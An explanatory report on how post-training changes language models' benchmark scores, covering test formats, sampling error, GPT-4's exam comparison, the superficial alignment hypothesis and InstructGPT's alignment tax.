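# Benchmark scores of base and post-trained versions of the same language models

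## Base models, post-trained models and how each is tested

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers train the model in two phases. Pretraining, on a very large body of text, produces a *base model*. Post-training, which is all later training, turns the base model into a *post-trained model* that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers release post-trained models under labels such as chat, instruct or thinking. Some developers publish test scores for both versions. Because the two versions differ only by post-training, the gap between their scores could help show how post-training affects ability. In some published pairs the post-trained version scores higher and in others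 it scores lower, and the size of the gap also varies. These gaps are hard to interpret, partly because developers often give the two versions different tests.

### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in real text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material in a late stage called mid-training, and then on a smaller set of long documents. A base model has learned facts, grammar, programming languages and a good deal of mathematics, but it only continues text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base.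 Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about a senator from Arizona, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is usually the first step of post-training. The model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. It still learns to predict the next token, but the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers exclude the prompt from the loss calculation so that the model learns to produce answers and not to imitate users. Developers also make smaller adjustments to the model at each step than in pretraining, typically by a factor of ten to a hundred. Instruction tuning uses far less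 text than pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model was trained on 3.4 billion tokens at this stage, less than a thousandth of the number used to train its base model. When a stronger model writes the example answers, developers call this distillation.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer token by token, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also makes poor ones less likely. RLHF mostly affects tone, format and helpfulness. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so too much training against it can make answers worse.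 Some developers, including the Olmo team, use a related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The model earns a reward if its final number on a mathematics problem matches the key, or if the code it writes passes a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. RLVR has been important in developing thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This training can take a lot of computing. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of GPU time, roughly 5% of what DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model, and the Olmo team trained its largest thinking model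 for an extra 21 days on 224 GPUs. Some post-trained models skip the earlier steps, and the Olmo team also released versions that went straight from the base model to RLVR.

### The tests

Nine tests recur in the published comparisons.

| Test | Contents | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 exam questions in 57 subjects, four options each | The right letter |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options | The right letter |
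| GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | The right final number |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from school mathematics competitions | The right final expression |
| AIME | 30 questions a year from an American invitational contest | The right whole number |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to complete | Code that passes the tests |
| MBPP | Basic Python programming tasks | Code that passes the tests |
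| IFEval | Requests with checkable constraints, such as a minimum length | An answer that meets the constraints |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problem reports from open-source software | A repair that passes the project's tests |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro test knowledge, though not knowledge alone. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, built MMLU to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, with questions from law, medicine, history, physics and other fields. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed MMLU's easy and faulty questions, added problems that require several steps of reasoning, and added answer options so that guessing succeeds less often. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU and a little over 10% on MMLU-Pro, so a score of 30% is close to chance on MMLU but well above it on MMLU-Pro.

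Some of these tests are poorly suited to base models. IFEval consists of instructions, and SWE-bench Verified requires a model to work through a large codebase. Ettinger and colleagues test their base models on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP but use IFEval and AIME only for the post-trained ones. Such tests often have no base score to compare with the post-trained score.

### One question, two exams

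Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate MMLU with a puzzle about invented units. A base model receives such a puzzle at the end of a *few-shot prompt*, a text that shows solved examples before the question. With one solved example instead of the usual five, and with the wording simplified, the prompt looks like this:

```
Multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics.

How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100?
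A. 75   B. 76   C. 22   D. 23
Answer: B

Four daps are worth seven yaps. Five yaps are worth three baps.
How many daps are worth 42 baps?
A. 28   B. 21   C. 40   D. 30
Answer:
```

The prompt's layout makes a letter the most likely continuation, even though the prompt contains no instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D, and count the highest as its answer. Suppose the model gives C 31%, A 27%, B 22% and D 12%, with the remaining 8% spread over all other tokens. If C is correct, the model gets full credit, even though it gave C a probability of only 31%. Because the model doesn't have to write an answer, it can't lose credit for formatting one incorrectly.

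Testers can instead let the base model write and then look for the answer in its text. They generally use this method for GSM8K and MATH-500, because these benchmarks have no answer options to compare, and they include worked examples in the prompt. After answering, base models tend to write another question and answer that too. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, therefore stop the model as soon as it writes "Problem:", the word that opens each question in their prompt. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) likewise combines few-shot prompts for base models with fixed stopping points.

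Testers usually give a post-trained model the same puzzle without solved examples. They put it in a *chat template*, which uses fixed markers to separate user and assistant turns in the model's input. One marker opens the user's turn, which contains the instructions, the question and its options. A second marker closes that turn, and a third opens the assistant's. The model was trained on these markers throughout post-training, and the last one prompts it to answer. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, reproduces the instruction that the Tülu 3 team used for MMLU, which tells the model to reason concisely, then finish with a set phrase and the letter of its answer in parentheses. A good response to the puzzle would work out that 42 baps make 70 yaps and 70 yaps make 40 daps, so the answer is (C).

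Grading that response takes an *answer extractor*, a program that finds the final answer in the text. Extractors follow different rules. Wang and colleagues search for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then for a second pattern, and if both searches fail, they pick an option at random. The extractor in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of small models from the company Liquid AI, first looks for a letter at the start of any of the last five lines, then tries several other patterns. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) uses a small language model as the extractor and withholds the question from it so that it can't supply its own answer. Under the rules of Wang and colleagues, a model that does the arithmetic correctly but ends with "so forty daps", without naming a letter, would be marked right only by chance, about one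 time in ten on a ten-option question.

A base model's score on a few-shot multiple-choice test is therefore not strictly comparable with a post-trained model's score on a test that grades generated text. The base model saw solved examples and had to choose a letter immediately, while the post-trained model saw no examples but could work through the problem first, and it could lose credit for wording its answer badly. The difference between the two scores combines the effects of post-training and of changing the test, and the published scores alone are not enough to separate them. Olmo 3 is a clear example because it is documented in such detail. Ettinger and colleagues test the base model on MMLU with five-shot multiple choice, but they test the post-trained models on the same questions by having them generate text and extracting the answers.

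Testing both versions in the same format does not fully solve the problem, because each format favours one of them. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, warns that the Llama 3 base model was not trained on the special tokens in the chat version's template, and recommends a different prompt. A format can also be unsuited to a post-trained model. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises a widely used testing program for putting an opening line of reasoning in the chat prompt, because Qwen 3 models should reason inside a marked section of their own output.

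The meaning of a score depends partly on whether the test grades the answer a model writes or the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, grades written answers and notes that this may mix regional knowledge with skill at following instructions. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) rewrote each answer option as a plain statement and checked which statement a model found most probable. After testing 95 models, they concluded that these rankings and prompted answers are not interchangeable, although probabilities read in the original question format behaved much like prompted answers. This exception is relevant to MMLU scores for base models, which generally come from the original format.

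### Percentage points and sampling error

Scores are percentages, and this report compares them in *percentage points* ("points" below). A model that goes from 50% to 60% has gained 10 points, though it answers 20% more questions correctly.

Any score also carries *sampling error*, because the questions on a test are only a sample of those it might have contained. With a different set of equally hard questions, the same model would score a little higher or lower. The usual measure of this spread is the standard error. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, it is

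√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

On a 60-question test at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/60), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, which here is roughly 70% to 90%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is about 7 points on the 30 questions of one year's AIME, 1.8 on MATH-500, 1.1 on GSM8K and 0.3 on MMLU. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, includes standard errors in its extended results, but many developers publish only the score.

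A comparison of a base model with its post-trained version should use the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both versions answer the same questions, which helps because questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. Suppose that on a 60-question test the base model gets 45 right and the post-trained model gets 48, a gain of 5 percentage points. If six questions went from wrong to right and three went from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is about 5 points, as large as the gain itself. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of nearly 8 points.

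A second source of noise is that models that write their answers usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can score differently on the same questions from one run to the next. Lambert reports that across three runs of 14 models during the development of Olmo 3, the standard deviation was 0.22 points on MMLU, 0.88 on IFEval, and 0.54 on AIME after averaging 32 attempts at each question. Averaging reduces the noise from random token choices, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 AIME questions.

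### Three competing answers

Published comparisons of base and post-trained versions of the same model have led to three views of how post-training affects test scores. One is that scores stay the same. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a set of exams hardly changed between its base and post-trained versions, which fits the view that a model gains its abilities in pretraining and that post-training mainly changes how it presents them. Another is that scores fall. Early RLHF models lost points on some tasks, and researchers called this an *alignment tax*, meaning a loss of capability caused by training a model to behave as people want. The third is that scores rise. Recent open models have made large gains after post-training in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. Some who hold this view think post-training adds new abilities, while others think it gets the model to show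 abilities it already has, which is called *elicitation*.

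## The case that post-training leaves scores unchanged

The main evidence for this view is an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process" and that RLHF did not significantly affect them.

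### GPT-4 on 28 exams

The exams include American university admission tests, Advanced Placement (AP) tests that school pupils take for college credit, mathematics contests, a self-assessment programme for doctors and three theory exams for sommeliers. For each exam, OpenAI gave the model solved questions with explanations and answers. The published example of this prompt opens with "ANSWER KEY". The model wrote an explanation for the new question and then chose a letter. This few-shot prompt suited the base model and let both versions reason before answering.

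The table shows 11 of the 28 exams. The changes in the number of right answers are calculated from the percentages and the question counts that OpenAI lists elsewhere in its report.

| Exam | Questions | Base | RLHF | Change in points | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 | +8 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 | +3 |
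| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 | +7 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 | +4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 | +5 |
| Advanced Sommelier | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +2.3 | +9 |
| AP Biology | 60 | 98.3% | 96.7% | −1.6 | −1 |
| Medical self-assessment (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −3.2 | −34 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 | −3 |
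| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 | −4 |
| **Average of all 28 exams** | | **73.7%** | **74.0%** | **+0.3** | |

Across the full set, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. The average absolute change was about 5.5 points, so individual exam scores moved far more than the overall average did. Much of this could be chance. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12 amounts to three questions, and the 13.3-point loss on AP Microeconomics to four. If two equally able models each took a separate set of exams of these lengths, sampling error alone would make their scores differ by about 6 points per exam. The two versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions, which should have made chance differences smaller, so some of the changes may be real, but the published scores are not enough to tell which ones.

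The drop on the medical exam is the most likely to be real, because that exam is so long and other researchers found something similar. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the released GPT-4 with its base model on 14 medical datasets, and the base model did 3–5% better.

The average change across exams is much less noisy than the change on any one exam. If we treat the 28 changes as a sample, the average has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3. OpenAI weighted the exams equally, so 25 AMC 12 questions counted as much as 1,080 medical ones. Weighting every question equally instead gives 78.0% for the base model and 77.8% for the RLHF version. With either weighting, the results are good evidence against a large average change on exams of this kind.

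Two versions of a model can have the same average score while answering different questions correctly. The RLHF version got 61 more answers right in total on the 13 exams where its score rose, and 68 fewer on the other 15. At least 129 answers therefore changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, for a net loss of only seven. The true number could be much higher, because gains and losses can also cancel within an exam, and OpenAI did not publish results for individual questions.

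The average could also hide a difference between subjects. On the nine exams in mathematics, statistics, physics and chemistry, the RLHF version gained 4.5 points on average, while on the other 19 it lost 1.6. This is weak evidence at best, because the gain is only about one and a half times its standard error, and counting the two economics exams as quantitative would shrink it to less than 2 points.

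### Limits of the GPT-4 comparison

OpenAI left out the exams' free-response questions, which ask for essays or worked solutions. It had posed them as plain requests and judged that this probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions. Leaving them out made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the part of the exams closest to what post-training teaches. The comparison covers how well the two versions choose among options after seeing solved examples, but not how well they answer ordinary requests, which is how most people use a post-trained model.

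The scores also match those from OpenAI's text-only runs, which replaced each picture with a meaningless file name, so both versions lacked information they needed for questions that depended on a graph or a painting. Some questions had appeared in GPT-4's training text, including 82% of those in AP English Literature, but OpenAI found that this made little difference to scores overall.

Most of the other benchmark results in the report, such as 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval, are for the base model alone. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, is an exception. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on it, but GPT-4 improved greatly after RLHF, so the flat average does not extend to everything OpenAI measured. RLHF also made the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

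The effect on scores also depends on the kind of post-training. OpenAI used RLHF in 2023 to make GPT-4 follow users' intentions and refuse harmful requests. Rewarding answers that people prefer is unlikely to make a model much better at chemistry, so a flat average is roughly what one would expect. The GPT-4 result is therefore weak evidence about models trained with RLVR.

OpenAI's earlier models followed a similar pattern. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) compared the base model code-davinci-002 with its descendant text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with instruction tuning and then RLHF. The descendant matched the base model or scored slightly worse on most benchmarks, but not on coding. The study also found that instruction tuning helped weaker base models more than stronger ones.

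### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The theory behind this view is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which *LIMA* (2023) proposed. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this account, a base model can already produce helpful answers, along with many other continuations learned from text such as forum arguments, encyclopedia entries and exam papers. Post-training makes helpful answers the default.

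If post-training teaches only this, a little of it should be enough. The LIMA team trained a base model on just 1,000 examples. Its answers beat those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as many. They also beat those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, by a smaller margin, although it was trained with RLHF. GPT-4 was generally better than LIMA, but when GPT-4 acted as the judge, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

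Supporters of the hypothesis make two other arguments. First, developers can adapt a model by training a small set of added parameters, often less than 1% of the model's total. Second, they may not need to train it at all. In 2024 Lin and colleagues introduced URIAL, a prompt that combines an explanation of the task with a few examples. With this prompt, a base model follows instructions without any change to its parameters.

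None of this directly shows that exam scores stay the same. LIMA's comparisons measured which answers a judge preferred, and a judge can prefer a well-presented answer from a model that is worse at mathematics. The hypothesis also concerns where abilities come from, while a benchmark measures whether a model uses them under particular conditions. A base model could have an ability and still fail a test that doesn't show the expected format. The hypothesis therefore predicts unchanged scores only if the test supplies what post-training would have taught, and the solved examples in OpenAI's exam prompts supplied much of it.

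Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that a little post-training is enough. They found that scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts kept improving as they added post-training examples. The improvement followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples brought a similar proportional change. Suitable post-training also made models better at using knowledge they had not learned in pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, and argued for testing models on objective benchmarks as well as human preferences.

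*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate superficial changes from deeper ones. It defined superficial changes as those that could come from adjusting a model's output layer, the last step, which turns internal calculations into token probabilities. This adjustment made a base model safer and less toxic. It also improved the model's results on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, but the fully post-trained model still did better on both.

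### Measuring how much a base model needs to be told

These critics and supporters were partly arguing about words, because the hypothesis did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of computer programs. Take a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with parameters *θ*. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

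C(*T*<sub>δ</sub> | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that can use the model and scores at least *δ* on *T*.

A program to solve word problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would need to handle English, planning and arithmetic. If a short program can solve them by calling a base model, then the base model already contained most of what the task requires. The superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that this is true of many hard tasks.

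No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and recorded their lengths and scores. Some programs contained a compressed prompt with solved examples. Others contained data for fine-tuning the model, or a small set of extra parameters to attach to it. A program's length included this material but not standard software libraries. The main experiments used SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, taken at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training.

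With an almost bare prompt, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not raise it much further. On IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with programs of little more than a megabyte, whereas pretraining had used terabytes of text.

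This strongly supports one part of the hypothesis. A few hundred bytes cannot teach a model arithmetic, so the largest model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. The result also shows that base scores can mislead. Depending on the prompt, a tester could report that this model solves fewer than a third of grade-school problems or nearly three quarters of them, so post-training could appear to add a great deal or very little.

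In a further experiment, Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the best scores they could get from the pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3, using programs of any length they tried. The post-trained version scored higher on both GSM8K (82.8% against 58.4%) and IFEval (70.5% against 49.6%). Post-training also made it possible to reach high scores with much shorter programs. The smaller pretrained Olmo 3 model needed a program of roughly 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, whereas post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 1 kilobyte.

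Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining. The higher maximum score after post-training is harder to explain that way. The search could not cover every possible program, so a better one might have achieved a higher score with the pretrained model. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had also seen the training questions for GSM8K and IFEval during post-training, which could account for part of the gain. But the definition no longer implies that scores stay level. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Under their version of the hypothesis, pretraining can supply most of an ability while post-training still adds more than 20 points.

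### Solved examples compared with instruction tuning

Another way to test the view is to compare a base model given solved examples with an instruction-tuned model given none. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, did this with 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. They tuned 90 models on data from 37 existing language tasks and tested them on tasks inside and outside that set. Because they did the tuning themselves, they knew which tasks each model had been tuned on.

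The table gives some of their results for the larger Llama 2 model. They graded most tasks by similarity to a reference answer, so the scores are best compared within a row.

| Task | Used in tuning? | Base, no examples | Base, solved examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | Yes | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| MNLI (the same, with more varied text) | Yes | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
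| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Yes | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | No | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | No | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| GSM8K | No | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |

The tuned model scored far higher than the base model on the tasks it was trained on. But the base model with solved examples did slightly better on all six of the tasks furthest from the tuned model's training, which include the last three in the table. The choice of baseline matters a lot on GSM8K, where the tuned model scored 50 points higher than the base model without examples but 7 points lower than the same base model with them.

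Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of the base models given examples, and the tuned models solved none of the unfamiliar tasks that the base models failed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not create fundamentally new capabilities, and that pretraining data limits both kinds of model. The correlation alone does not establish this, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together while one is much higher. The tuned model's advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, which is better evidence.

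The conclusion may not extend to current post-trained models. Each tuned model was trained on 20,000 examples once, with no reinforcement learning. There were few unfamiliar tasks, and on some of them every version performed close to chance, so the tests could not have revealed much difference. The base model was also given solved examples of the exact task, an advantage that ordinary users rarely supply.

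### Evidence from thousands of open models

Each of these studies examined only a few model families. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested more than 2,000 further models. Their data cover six benchmarks and models released from 2022 to 2026. They asked what score developers can expect after post-training, given the amount of computing used to pretrain the base model.

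For each benchmark, a curve fitted to the scores of post-trained models marks the 98th percentile, the score that only about 2% of models with the same pretraining compute exceed. The curve uses this percentile instead of the single best score because the best score may come from a lucky run or from a model that has seen the test questions. One small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

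They then compared official base models with this curve. The base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and the hardest level of MATH. They also compared each base model with its best-scoring post-trained descendant. The gains were largest on IFEval and MATH, and much smaller on MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the reasoning collections BBH and MuSR. Choosing the best of many descendants should exaggerate the benefit of post-training, so the small gains on these last four tests are stronger evidence that it changes their scores little.

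For tests like MMLU-Pro, this supports the view more broadly than GPT-4 alone can. The MMLU-Pro curve also stayed fairly stable from one period to the next after accounting for pretraining compute, which suggests that newer post-training methods did little to raise it. The MATH curve kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th-percentile score rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better base models contributed to both increases, so these figures do not isolate the effect of post-training, but they are hard to reconcile with a general claim that pretraining compute determines a model's scores.

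Post-trained models' scores also rose consistently with pretraining compute, whereas a base model with more compute sometimes scored lower than one with less. Zhang and colleagues infer that compute predicts a model's potential better than its base score does. If so, some base models' scores understate their abilities.

Test format may partly explain why gains differ between benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard grades the four tests with small gains by the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, but it grades written answers on MATH and IFEval. The small gain on MMLU-Pro was therefore measured without letting the model reason before answering, and a post-trained model that could do so might gain more.

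## The case that post-training lowers scores

A year before GPT-4, OpenAI found that RLHF had made some of its models worse at reading comprehension and translation, an early example of the alignment tax. Other researchers have since found similar losses in small open models, as well as losses that ordinary accuracy scores don't measure. After post-training, a model's confidence often becomes a less reliable sign of whether it is right, and its answers become more predictable.

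### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They tuned three sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on example answers and then applied RLHF with the PPO algorithm. They tested the models from each stage on existing language tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

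The table shows four tests on which the largest model scored lower than GPT-3 after RLHF. SQuADv2 consists of questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP's questions require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. Both are scored by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. The translation test is scored by BLEU, which also measures overlap with a reference. HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene and is scored by accuracy.

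| Test | Solved examples? | GPT-3 | After instruction tuning | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
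| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With solved examples in the prompt, the RLHF model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 13 below on translation, 7.5 below on DROP and 3 below on HellaSwag. SQuADv2 and DROP have roughly 10,000 questions each, so each score has a standard error of half a point or less, and the drops on these two benchmarks are too large to be due to chance.

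Some of the loss came from instruction tuning, before RLHF. On HellaSwag with solved examples, instruction tuning lowered the score by 5 points, and RLHF then raised it by almost 2. On DROP without examples, instruction tuning accounted for nearly 12 of the 14.5 points lost. On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the loss came during RLHF. A few scores rose, including one on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion. The RLHF model scored 71.1% there, compared with 61.4% for GPT-3, though RTE has only 277 questions.

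### Mixing pretraining text back in

RLHF trained InstructGPT only on prompts from OpenAI's customers, so little in the training maintained its ability at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a share of the original pretraining text. They named this variant PPO-ptx. It trains the model to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(π<sub>RL</sub>(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y* | *x*))] + *γ* E<sub>pretrain</sub>[log π<sub>RL</sub>(*x*)].

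In the first part, *x* is a customer's prompt, *y* is the answer from the model in training (π<sub>RL</sub>), and *r* is the reward model's score. The term with *β* is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its instruction-tuned starting point (π<sub>SFT</sub>). In the last part, *x* is pretraining text, and the model is rewarded for giving that text a high probability, as in pretraining. Setting *γ* to zero gives plain RLHF. A *γ* of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

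With solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered all the points lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of those lost on DROP and translation. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The contractors who compared the models' answers liked those from PPO-ptx about as much as those from plain RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of a stronger penalty. Raising *β* to 100 times its usual value on the smallest model greatly reduced the reward but did not recover the lost points. They concluded that the pretraining text itself was essential.

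The remaining losses depend heavily on the prompt. On DROP, the PPO-ptx model trailed GPT-3 by 12.3 points without solved examples and by 1.9 with them. F1 scoring may partly explain the difference, because it penalises wordy answers. The reference answer to one DROP question is "25 to 44". A model that replies "It was people aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so a simple word-by-word F1 calculation gives it 60%. Solved examples show the model how short an answer should be. They helped the plain RLHF model much less, and it remained 18 points behind on SQuADv2 even with examples.

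These public tests also covered only a small part of what people used the models for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI accepted small losses on the tests in exchange for answers people liked much better. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

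### Larger models

A month later, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite result. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Their smaller models lost points after RLHF. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained points when the prompt included no solved examples and scored about the same as before when it did. The large models did worse only on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF does essentially no harm to large models, possibly because larger models forget less when they train on something new. They warned that studying only small models could mislead. Anthropic had also found in an earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), that modest alignment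 methods did not harm large models.

On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, OpenAI's largest model lost more points than its smaller ones, so small size can't fully explain the drops. On SQuADv2 without solved examples in the prompt, plain RLHF lowered the score by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion.

The two companies differed in at least two other ways. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while OpenAI's biggest losses were on tests that compare written answers with a reference. Anthropic also skipped instruction tuning. It first trained its models to behave as if a prompt had asked them to be helpful, and then used reinforcement learning. When prompts included solved examples, OpenAI's loss on HellaSwag arose during instruction tuning. Skipping that step could explain why Anthropic got a different result on the same test, but neither company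 ran the experiment that would settle the question.

### Trading reward for task scores

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured how benchmark scores changed during RLHF. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations that users had shared online, and then applied a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model generated several answers to each prompt and was trained on the one that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The comparison starts from the instruction-tuned model, so it leaves out any gains or losses from instruction tuning itself.

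Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the loss, such as stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters, or training only a small set of added ones. These methods protected task scores but gave up some reward. The best balance came from averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

*θ*<sub>average</sub> = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>before</sub> + *α* *θ*<sub>after</sub>.

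Changing *α* from 0 to 1 produces a range of models between the two. At a given reward, the averaged models generally kept higher task scores than models produced by the other methods. Mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Lin and colleagues used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but this was only about 0.03% of the model's pretraining data. They suggest that such a small sample left some abilities out.

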